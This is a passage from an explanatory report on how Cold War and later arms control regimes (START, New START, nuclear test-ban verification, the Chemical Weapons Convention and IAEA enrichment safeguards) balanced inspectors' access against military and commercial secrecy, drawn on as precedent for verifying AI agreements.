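INF inspectors mostly confirmed that weapons were gone. START and New START allowed both countries to keep large nuclear forces, so inspectors had to keep returning to working bases. The two treaties required different disclosures, as the Congressional Research Service, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describe them:

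| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| **Warheads on a missile** | A fixed number for each type, usually the most it had carried in tests | The actual number on each missile |
| **Short-notice inspections per year** | 28 | 18 |
| **Serial numbers in the shared database** | Mobile long-range missiles | All long-range missiles and bombers under the limits |
| **Flight-test data** | No encryption | Exchange on up to five launches a year |
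| **Missile factories** | Permanent posts at plants assembling mobile missiles | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves |

There were fewer inspections under New START than under START, but inspectors' access did not fall as much as the number of inspections did. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, inspectors could collect in one New START visit information that had sometimes taken two visits under START, and Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

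Ten of the 18 visits could include a warhead count. The host first listed how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile at random, and the host showed them its front end. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to protect sensitive information, as long as the number remained clear. Each cover could hide only one warhead, so the inspectors could count the shapes without seeing what was underneath.

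This was a spot check. If one missile in 20 carried extra warheads, ten random picks in a year would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one of them. Over three years, the chance would rise to about 79 percent. Actual inspections were less random, because the team had to choose a base first and could spend some visits on bombers. But the host had to expose at most ten missiles a year, out of up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

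Both countries worried that a cover hiding the shape of one warhead might also hide a second. The SS-25 missile carried only one, and a START document from the U.S. Department of Defense describes how Russia was to help inspectors confirm this. Russia would let them take more measurements of the cover, examine it visually and rely on seals, so that they could be sure it was the same arrangement they had seen at a demonstration. Inspectors could therefore check the cover more closely without seeing any more of the warhead.

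Similar doubts arose about the American Trident II, a submarine missile that START counted as carrying eight warheads. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States affirmed that it put no more than eight on each missile and referred to a demonstration it had held to resolve the concerns. By then START had been in operation for more than a decade, and the two sides were still negotiating about covers.

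Telemetry, the technical readings a missile sends back during a test flight, was sensitive because it revealed how the whole missile performed, not just how many warheads it carried. START counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests, so each side wanted telemetry to see for itself what those tests involved. New START counted actual warheads and needed much less telemetry, but it required each side to declare how many warheads individual missiles carried, which START had never done.

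### Mobile launchers and other weapons nearby

START tracked mobile missiles by tying them to known bases. Each missile had a serial number, and the host country announced when it moved one to another facility or sent launchers out on an exercise. An official analysis of the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists, lists 12 types of inspection, including one for mobile launchers after an exercise. Inspectors could therefore count the launchers at their bases, where their position was not secret.

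The treaty, whose text Equipo Nizkor reproduces, allowed either country to disperse its forces to protect them from attack, and to suspend inspections and notifications while they were dispersed. Without this right, a government that feared an attack would have had to choose between keeping the treaty and hiding its missiles. But the suspension meant that each side might be unable to check the other's forces when it most wanted to.

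New START inspectors also came close to weapons the treaty did not limit. The United States had converted four missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. If one of them was in port when a Russian team visited the base, the team could check that its launch tubes still could not fire ballistic missiles. The treaty allowed only six such checks over its lifetime, and no more than two on any one submarine. Russia could confirm the conversions but could not use the treaty to track the submarines' conventional missions.

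### How the access ended

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their New START inspections in 2011, according to the US government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). In August 2022, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that Russian inspectors did not have equal access, the Arms Control Association reported. The following February, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. New START expired in February 2026, as the Federation of American Scientists discusses in *The Aftermath*.

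The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes a State Department assessment from January 2025, after inspections had stopped. The department had high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without inspections, intelligence could still rule out a large violation, but it could not settle small differences that an inspector standing in front of an open missile might have resolved.

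### Why Moscow agreed

Better satellites, a technology that was easier to inspect and a new Soviet leadership helped make the INF Treaty possible. The practical terms of the inspections also made them easier to accept. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's government agreed in principle to intrusive inspections. By July 1987, it had accepted exchanges of data and visits to missile sites.

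The Soviet Union also stood to gain from inspections, because it planned to keep building the SS-25 and had to show that these missiles were not SS-20s. According to Harahan's history, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting Americans use approved sensors and imaging devices at the Votkinsk gate. Keeping a missile it valued gave the Soviet government a stronger incentive to allow inspection than a general wish for openness would have.

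The inspections were also narrow. Inspectors went to listed military sites with agreed boundaries and looked for objects several meters long that they could count and measure. They had no reason to question engineers or read documents on missile design. The main exception was Magna, a private company's working plant, where the Soviet inspectors stayed outside the fence.

Reciprocity gave each government a reason not to restrict the other's inspectors. A restriction on Americans at Votkinsk could lead to the same restriction on Soviets at Magna, and officials at both posts constantly compared how the other side was treating their people. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* says this complicated the work because every decision at one site affected the other. Reciprocity continued under New START. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State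 Department's acting arms control chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that the two countries often declared inspections within a day of each other. Reciprocity also made the system fragile, as the Russian complaint of 2022 showed.

Inspectors gained access in stages. SALT I relied on satellites alone, and START's negotiators closely watched the monitoring posts set up under the INF Treaty before they extended inspections to long-range forces. Some of this access was later reduced. Russia wanted looser rules on mobile missiles because only its own forces were subject to them, and the United States could agree because it had spent 15 years counting those missiles as they entered and left service.

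### What each side feared, and what it lost

According to an article in The American Conservative, the Soviet Union had feared for decades that American inspectors would be spies. The choice of the first two American commanders at Votkinsk probably did not ease that fear. Both had served as military attachés in Moscow, a job that normally includes gathering information about the host's armed forces.

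The United States had the same fear about Soviet inspectors. It included counterintelligence officers in the teams that received them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. A senior FBI agent ran the US inspection agency's counterintelligence program, according to a former officer of the agency writing in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*.

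None of these accounts describes an inspection that revealed a warhead design, a launcher's hiding place or a base's defenses. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because most of the accounts are American. A government that had learned something valuable would also have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the inspected country might never find out.

The losses that became public were smaller, and many came from foreign staff living next to a factory for years. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at the American post, studied the local medical system and wrote up her opinions of it. Lifflander learned that the Defense Ministry would fine the factory for late deliveries and that the town depended on it economically.

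The most useful thing inspectors learned may have been how few missiles there were to inspect after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet Union built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia later added fewer than ten a year. An American inspector at Votkinsk complained in 2009 that the work was monotonous and that months could go by without a missile to check.

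## What could verification at nuclear test sites reveal?

A state uses a nuclear test site to find out whether a new weapon design works, so foreign visitors there get much closer to its research than missile inspectors did, who counted weapons whose designs were already finished. The visitors might learn the yield, which is the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Signals from the explosion can also reveal how the device is built, and the preparations can offer clues about what kind of weapon the laboratories are developing. Among past inspections, this is the closest parallel to disclosing progress in AI research.

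### Three inspections or seven

Around 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but underground tests were hard to identify. An underground explosion typically releases less than 5 percent of its energy as seismic waves. Distant seismographs record these waves as a tremor, which seismologists could not always tell from an earthquake, as Daley notes in War on the Rocks. The United States wanted to send inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors.

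Suppose, for illustration, that 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. With three visits, they would have a 6 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and with seven visits a 14 percent chance. If there were five secret tests that year, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 28 percent with three visits and 55 percent with seven. The right number of visits therefore depended on how much secret testing a government was prepared to risk missing.

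The two sides' offers changed considerably. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies." In a letter of December 19, 1962, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections but accept two or three at most, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven. Officials within the Kennedy administration also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

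The Soviet position went from three inspections to none and back to three in just over two years, probably more because of politics than because of new estimates of what an inspector might see. The fear of spying was still plausible. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and inspectors investigating tremors would have gone wherever the ground had shaken, including near military sites unrelated to testing. Coe and Vaynman find that such concerns played a role in virtually every superpower arms negotiation of the Cold War.

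Western governments would not drop the inspections. They thought a ban without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with diplomats. But they had long favored a narrower ban as an alternative, and in July 1963 Khrushchev signaled he would accept one that left out underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and by July 25 the governments had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It also let both countries keep developing weapons through underground tests.

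### Measuring explosions from a distance

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. Neither ratified it at the time, but both said they would respect the limit. Monitors now had to estimate the size of an explosion at a known test site, which is easier than working out whether a tremor somewhere in a vast country was a bomb.

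The United States relied mainly on seismic stations outside the Soviet Union to estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. The State Department considered this method accurate to within a factor of two, according to *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988). For a 150-kiloton test, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Newer studies put the factor at 1.5 to 1.6, or 1.3 if the monitor first calibrated the test site, for example by measuring an explosion there with a second method.

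If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 200-kiloton test would appear legal about 21 percent of the time with an uncertainty factor of 2, 8 percent with a factor of 1.5, and 2 percent with a factor of 1.3. Repeated cheating is harder to hide. Lamb calculates that even with a factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test would have a 1 in 40 chance of appearing legal, and the chance that two such tests would both appear legal is 1 in 1,600.

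### A cable next to the bomb

The Reagan administration called measuring tests from a distance inadequate, and from 1983 it pressed for measurements at the test site. Its preferred technique, CORRTEX, uses a cable that the explosion destroys.

In a typical American test, engineers lowered the device and its measuring instruments down a shaft 250 to 650 meters deep and filled the shaft with sand and gravel. To use CORRTEX, the monitoring side would run an electrical cable down a second hole that passed within about 10 meters of the device. The explosion sends a shock wave through the rock. Close to the device, the pressure is so high that the rock behaves like a fluid, and a larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster.

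As the shock wave spreads, it crushes more and more of the cable. A recorder on the surface sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 millionths of a second, and each pulse bounces back from the crushed point. The recorder uses the travel time to locate that point to within about 5 centimeters. Analysts can then work out how far the shock wave has spread and estimate the yield with a formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory:

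R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t ÷ W^(1/3))^0.475

- R is the distance the shock wave has traveled, in meters.
- t is the time since the explosion, in thousandths of a second.
- W is the yield in kilotons, which the analysts solve for.

By the formula, the shock wave of a 150-kiloton explosion travels 15.1 meters in one thousandth of a second, and that of a 300-kiloton explosion travels 17.1 meters. Doubling the yield therefore moves the shock wave only two meters farther. According to Lamb, a one-meter error in the measured distance would make the yield estimate wrong by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit, so the monitor needs accurate surveys of both holes.

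The formula was fitted to measurements from past tests, mostly in the kinds of rock found in Nevada. Lamb shows that for one small test in loose sediment, the formula gave only about 60 percent of the true yield. A long canister can also distort the shock wave. To trust the result, the monitor needs to know what the rock is like and roughly how large the canister is, so a more accurate measurement requires more access to the host's test.

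### What the visitors might learn

A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, which the cable and recorder tend to pick up. CORRTEX uses the pulse's arrival to determine when the explosion occurred, but a detailed analysis of the pulse would also reveal sensitive information about the device's design and performance. Engineers designed the CORRTEX recorder to avoid collecting that information, and Lamb notes that the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. It could also require the Soviet team to keep its recorders in metal enclosures that block stray signals.

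Monitors could also learn from the preparations for a test. They would have to be present for the eight to ten weeks it took to drill the holes and install the equipment, and they would need to examine the outside of the canister. Lamb considered this a particular risk for nuclear directed-energy weapons, which are meant to channel a bomb's energy into a beam, because their tests tended to need larger and more complex canisters and instruments. Even without seeing inside, a monitor might guess that the host was working on such a weapon. The US government studied these risks and decided that it could accept Soviet monitors in Nevada.

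Another way to measure yield is radiochemistry, which analyzes the atoms the explosion leaves behind. The State Department judged CORRTEX's accuracy against radiochemistry results. But radiochemistry can reveal facts about the weapon's design, and a precise result may require knowing some of the design beforehand, so governments did not usually consider it for monitoring treaties.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

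The Soviet Union preferred seismic methods, while the United States preferred CORRTEX. In April 1987, the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both countries' test sites to compare the two methods. Specialists from the weapons laboratories met in Geneva that year to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In January 1988, 20 experts from each country visited the other country's test site. The agreement on how to run the experiment, signed that May, was 105 single-spaced pages long, including its annex.

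The Soviet Union first proposed that each country supply the device for the explosion at the other's site, so that the visitors would have an independent estimate of the yield. Instead, each country exploded its own device, which kept the weapons out of the rival's hands but left the visitors without an independent estimate to test their instruments against. The two sides agreed to treat the result from a cable in the same shaft as the device as the true yield.

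The Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place on August 17, 1988. According to press reports that Lamb cites, the Americans expected about 140 kilotons, and their seismic network confirmed that figure. Their two CORRTEX cable measurements came out slightly above 150 and slightly above 160. Lamb calculates that if CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department said, the chance of two results that high was about one in 300. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to check the yield with radiochemistry. The distant seismic instruments seem to have done better than the intrusive cables in this test, though a single test can't settle which method is better.

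The second explosion took place on September 14 at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with 45 American scientists, diplomats and nuclear experts present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Monitors Soviet A-Test*. The US government declared the same day that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). This is weak evidence, because the government was promoting the method and had little time to analyze the second test.

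Both countries revealed more than the yields of two explosions. Six of the Soviet scientists preparing for Kearsarge were at the Nevada site during three other American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. To help calibrate the seismic measurements, each side also gave the other its yield estimates for five earlier tests and data on the local geology. Lamb points out that the United States could use what it learned to improve its estimates of past Soviet tests as well as future ones. Helping to calibrate a test site therefore also made the monitor's old recordings more informative. Daley raises a similar concern about AI monitoring, that a rival could store data today and learn more from it later with better tools.

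### From experiment to treaty rules

In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It allowed cable measurements at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and visits to collect rock samples at tests above 35 kilotons. The testing country could examine the visitors' equipment before they used it. The protocol also provided for "anti-intrusiveness devices" to keep sensitive electrical signals out of the visitors' recorders. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2024), the success of the joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification on December 11, 1990.

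The 50-kiloton threshold kept foreign cables away from most smaller tests. Distant seismographs could monitor these well enough, because a test declared at 40 kilotons would have to be nearly four times as large to break the treaty's yield limit. As remote measurement improved, inspectors were needed only for tests near the limit.

Moscow was also agreeing to much less than it had refused in 1963. The visitors would measure an explosion the host had announced, at a known site on an agreed date, with equipment the host had inspected. CORRTEX would not have helped in 1963, since it can't detect a secret test. But Gorbachev's government was also accepting American inspectors at missile bases in the same period, so the narrower task and better equipment do not fully explain why Moscow agreed.

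### Searching for a secret test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. Inspectors might therefore have to investigate a tremor far from any test site, the harder problem that negotiators faced in 1963. They would have much more evidence than their predecessors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of 300 sensor stations that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests, and reports no known major failure of this system.

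Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022), a member state can request an inspection, which needs approval from at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members. This protects states from being inspected on a rival's word alone, but 22 members could block a justified request by voting no or abstaining. The treaty sets no annual quota of inspections like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over.

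Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometers, with no two points more than 50 kilometers apart. An area this large allows for error in locating a tremor, but it could easily include a military base or a weapons laboratory. The host therefore has a right to managed access and can declare restricted areas of up to 4 square kilometers each, totaling no more than 50 square kilometers, or 5 percent of the largest permitted search area. If it keeps inspectors out of one of these areas, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation there.

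The host can also limit radiation measurements to showing whether the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection are present. Inspectors could then look for signs of a nuclear explosion without collecting the detailed readings that might reveal a weapon's design. No government has yet had to rely on these protections in a real dispute, because the treaty is not in force.

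## How were trade secrets protected at chemical and nuclear-fuel plants?

Private companies run most chemical plants and some uranium enrichment plants, and a company can lose its market if a competitor learns how it makes a product. A government that admits inspectors to such a plant risks exposing the company's trade secrets, whereas missile bases and nuclear test sites belonged mostly to governments, which could decide which of their own secrets to risk. These plants are therefore the closest precedent for inspecting data centers that belong to AI companies.

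### What a chemical plant has to hide

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit private factories because some handle chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A factory could therefore make weapons itself or divert ingredients to someone else who would.

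The valuable knowledge at a plant is how the company makes its main product, including the temperature, the order of the steps and the catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up). The product itself is rarely a secret. The size of the reactors shows how much the plant can produce, and shipping records show who buys the product.

Yield, the share of raw material that ends up as product, is sensitive because it reveals a plant's costs. If a raw material costs $1,000 a tonne, a plant with a 90 percent yield spends about $1,110 on it for every tonne of product it sells, while a plant with an 80 percent yield spends $1,250. A company that knew a competitor's yield would know how far it could cut its own price before the competitor lost money.

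Samples are a particular worry because an instrument sensitive enough to find traces of a nerve agent can also detect catalysts and by-products, from which a skilled chemist might work out much of the production process. A laboratory can also keep a sample and analyze it again years later, when an inspector's memory of the plant's piping would have faded.

### Industry helps write the rules

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body for American chemical companies, advised the treaty's negotiators during the 1980s, pressed for protection of business secrets and supported the finished treaty. The companies also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

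The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could learn from earlier agreements. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) compared the draft with the rules for nuclear safeguards and the INF Treaty. Neither was a perfect model, because INF inspectors went mainly to military sites and nuclear inspectors dealt with an industry much smaller than the chemical industry.

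Governments also tested the procedures in their own countries. The United States held a trial inspection at a chemical plant in West Virginia in 1989. Britain practiced short-notice inspections at its own military sites and concluded that a well-prepared host could protect most of its secrets and still show that it was complying. This experience helped persuade Britain to promote managed access.

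These trials tested procedures better than they tested protection against espionage. The inspectors came mostly from the host's own side. They could spot a slipped cover or a document left on a desk, but they had little reason to try as hard to uncover secrets as a foreign intelligence service would.

### Declarations and routine visits

The treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons and substances with few other uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively larger civilian markets. Companies report their activities to their own government, which passes the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The table combines reporting duties from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* with inspection counts from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General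 to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of plant | Example | What the yearly declaration covers | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | Production, acquisition, use, storage and trade | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Production, processing, use and trade | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Production and trade | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Many ordinary organic chemicals | General activity and a broad range of output | 130 |

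Declarations for the scheduled chemicals cover the past year and the activities a company expects in the next one, so they can reveal business plans before the company carries them out. The "other" plants disclose less because they report output only within wide ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. These ranges let the OPCW choose which plants to visit without revealing much to competitors about market share.

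Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant, and they can stay for up to 96 hours. At Schedule 3 and other plants, they give five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. They tour the site, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The notice gives the company time to put away sensitive papers. It would also give a cheat time to hide evidence, although rebuilding a production line in five days is much harder than putting away papers.

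The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but it warned in March that travel costs and poor security in some countries might keep it from completing the 2026 program.

Inspectors take samples on only a few of these visits. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reports six sampling missions that year, which would be 3 percent of the industry inspections. When inspectors do take samples on a routine visit, they usually analyze them at the plant with portable equipment, so the material doesn't have to leave. At most inspections, then, a company has to protect what visitors can see and read, but doesn't face the greater danger of chemical analysis.

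### What inspectors may ask and repeat

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, allows the organization to require only the minimum information it needs for its work. The host can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and can take whatever steps it thinks necessary to protect them, provided it still demonstrates compliance. Inspectors must also work in the least intrusive way that is effective.

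The OPCW classifies information by how much harm its release could cause and how much advantage it could give someone else. According to OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), harm to a commercial firm counts as well as harm to a state. Staff must not disclose what they learn to unauthorized people, even after leaving the organization.

Unlike an INF inspector, an OPCW inspector works for an international body and is not allowed to report to his own government. This is better for the host, at least on paper. A government could still secretly recruit an inspector, and many of the people qualified for the job come from countries with strong chemical industries.

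A state that accuses the OPCW of leaking its information can take the dispute to a Confidentiality Commission. At the commission's annual meeting in October 2025, the OPCW's deputy director-general said strict secrecy is essential because the treaty's checks are so intrusive, according to OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

### Extra protection in American law

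The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* added a second set of rules for inspections in the United States. Inspectors cannot examine a company's finances, prices, marketing, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. They can examine shipment records, which they need to check for diversion. A company therefore has to disclose some customers to prove that it is complying, which is unavoidable in Vaynman's terms.

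An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. The act bars employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining inspections, presumably because companies did not want a chemical weapons inspection to lead to fines for unrelated violations. The President can object to individual inspectors, and can consider the country's "economic well-being" as well as its security when doing so.

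Plant owners can take part in preparations for the agreement that governs visits to their site, observe the negotiations, and refuse an inspection without giving a reason. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it if the plant is on the treaty's reporting list and the visit meets certain conditions, including limits on how often inspectors come.

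Congress also allowed a company to sue the US government for compensation if it thinks an inspector has taken its trade secrets. The company has to present a plausible case, which the government then has to disprove. This unusual rule accounts for how hard it would be for a company to show where a competitor got its information.

The government can then try to recover the money abroad. It must impose sanctions for at least ten years on any inspector whose conduct made the government liable, and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the inspector to leak. A foreign government that knowingly encourages a leak faces sanctions for at least five years. The President must report to Congress every year on possible industrial espionage during inspections and on any company's claim that it lost trade secrets.

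Two other provisions do more than protect business. One forbids sending samples from inspections in the United States to laboratories abroad. The OPCW normally sends important samples to at least two approved laboratories, and these would have to be American. A country that accused the United States of making nerve agent would then have to trust American chemists to test the claim, an arrangement the United States would be unlikely to accept from Russia or Iran.

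The other provision, which is still part of the U.S. Code, lets the President refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The treaty gives members no such right, and the treaty would have little force if all of them claimed one. Protecting business secrets alone would not have required this power, because the act already protects them in many other ways.

### The inspection no state has requested

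Routine inspections cover only plants that the host has declared. For everything else, the treaty relies on challenge inspections, which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

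The host negotiates how much inspectors see. Under managed access, it can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching all of them. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. This limit protects trade secrets that samples could reveal, because the instrument could still detect a catalyst but would not report it. A host that keeps an area closed must try to prove its compliance there by other means, as under the nuclear test-ban treaty.

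States have had the right to request a challenge inspection for almost 30 years and have apparently never used it. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as "uncharted territory." The OPCW's long reviews of its work in November 2025 and March 2026 do not mention one. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to answer allegations of chemical attacks under the same article of the treaty, but a request for answers does not trigger an inspection.

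Syria was the obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW now says its declaration deliberately left out important parts of its weapons program. More than 100 locations may have been involved. Other governments instead used special investigations and political pressure. They may have worried that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear Syria, or that they would have to reveal the intelligence behind a request. Some may also not have wanted to be challenged in return.

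A search in Syria after the fall of the Assad government shows why inspectors need to reach a site quickly. In August 2025 the OPCW heard about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and Syria postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When a team arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on December 24 and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The new government was cooperating with the OPCW and promised to investigate, but a government that wanted to hide a violation could use a five-month delay to remove the evidence.

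Companies have undergone routine inspections for decades, which is good evidence that they can tolerate them. For challenge inspections, the only evidence comes from trials and the written rules, so it is hard to say how well managed access would protect secrets in a real confrontation.

American law might also slow down a challenge inspection. If the owner of an American site refused entry, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The accusing country might have to give an American judge enough evidence to justify the search, which could expose its spies.

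### What a centrifuge hall reveals

Uranium enrichment plants also have trade secrets to protect, including the design of their gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast rotor, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall and leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so an operator connects many of them into a cascade that passes the gas from one stage to the next. The rotor's material, length and speed are valuable to a competing company and would also help a government that wanted a bomb, so even under a treaty against nuclear weapons, inspectors have a reason not to learn them.

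In 1967, West German officials worried about Soviet industrial espionage. Their country was building a nuclear industry and hoped to export from it. Japan was in a similar position and demanded strict secrecy from inspectors. Both countries were being asked to accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty from which the United States and the Soviet Union, as nuclear-weapon states, were exempt. The treaty would already have put them at a military disadvantage, and leaked trade secrets would have added a commercial one.

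The standard IAEA safeguards agreement of the early 1970s addressed many of these fears. It limits routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" and lets the host keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can consult them. It also requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Under Britain's later protocol with the agency, published by the UK government (2024), the IAEA has the same duty, and the extra checks should be only as frequent and intensive as necessary.

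The host can also ask the agency to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive part of the process and measure only what crosses it. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can weigh the uranium entering and leaving and measure how much of it is uranium-235. The total mass must balance, and so must the mass of uranium-235:

feed = product + waste

feed × its enrichment = product × its enrichment + waste × its enrichment

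Inspectors can check the amount and uranium-235 content of the material entering and leaving an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. For example, if a plant takes in 100 kilograms of natural uranium containing 0.71 percent uranium-235, and the product contains 4 percent and the waste 0.25 percent, there should be about 12.3 kilograms of product and 87.7 kilograms of waste.

The method has two weaknesses. The first is that a small measuring error could hide enough uranium-235 for a bomb. A plant that ships 170 tonnes of 4 percent fuel a year handles 6,800 kilograms of uranium-235 in its product. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, less than half a percent of that total, as roughly enough for a first bomb. The second and worse weakness is that an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to bomb grade and take it out again without affecting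 the declared accounts. Ruling that out requires looking inside the boundary.

### Unannounced visits to the centrifuges

Disagreement over who could inspect, and how often, delayed a common approach for more than a decade. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, attributes the delay to disputes among governments, among inspectorates, and between the two groups, particularly over access to sensitive areas. The Hexapartite project brought these governments and inspectorates together in the early 1980s. American officials contributed several options for their planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, each with a different degree of access to the centrifuge halls.

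The result was an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced access. At a typical commercial plant of that period, inspectors could ask to enter the centrifuge halls four to 12 times a year, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. They followed an agreed route and looked for changes in the pipework or equipment that would suggest the plant was making highly enriched uranium. In two hours, an operator could cover a sensitive component but probably couldn't reconnect a cascade and remove all the evidence.

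If an illegal run took 30 days and inspectors chose their dates at random, 12 visits a year would give about a 64 percent chance that at least one fell during the run, and four visits would give about a 29 percent chance. These figures are upper limits on the chance that visits alone would detect the run, because the inspectors would also have to notice what they were seeing. But the operator would not know the dates, and the inspectors' accounts and seals might catch something the visits missed.

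Some cases remained unsettled after the model was agreed. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an IAEA negotiator recalls still working on the hexapartite arrangements with the British, the Dutch and the Americans in 1985. The IAEA now advises designers of new plants in *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*. Early planning can save a company from refitting a finished plant for inspectors, and it is easier to keep an inspection route away from secret machines before the plant is built.

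The enrichment companies eventually accepted inspectors' access to the centrifuge halls, the part of safeguards they had feared most. The inspectors gave up frequent access and detailed knowledge of the machines in exchange for limited access at times the operator could not predict. For detecting this kind of cheating, that was more useful than a long visit arranged weeks ahead.

### How often have secrets leaked?

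In 1998 the IAEA said it knew of no substantiated leak of commercial secrets through its inspections. This is useful evidence because the agency had been inspecting for decades and companies had good reason to complain about any leak. But the agency was judging its own record, and a company might never learn how a competitor got its design.

An industry insider committed the most damaging known theft of centrifuge technology. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to the enrichment company Urenco and used designs he obtained there to help build Pakistan's enrichment program. An employee with months of access to drawings could take far more than an inspector escorted along a fixed route.

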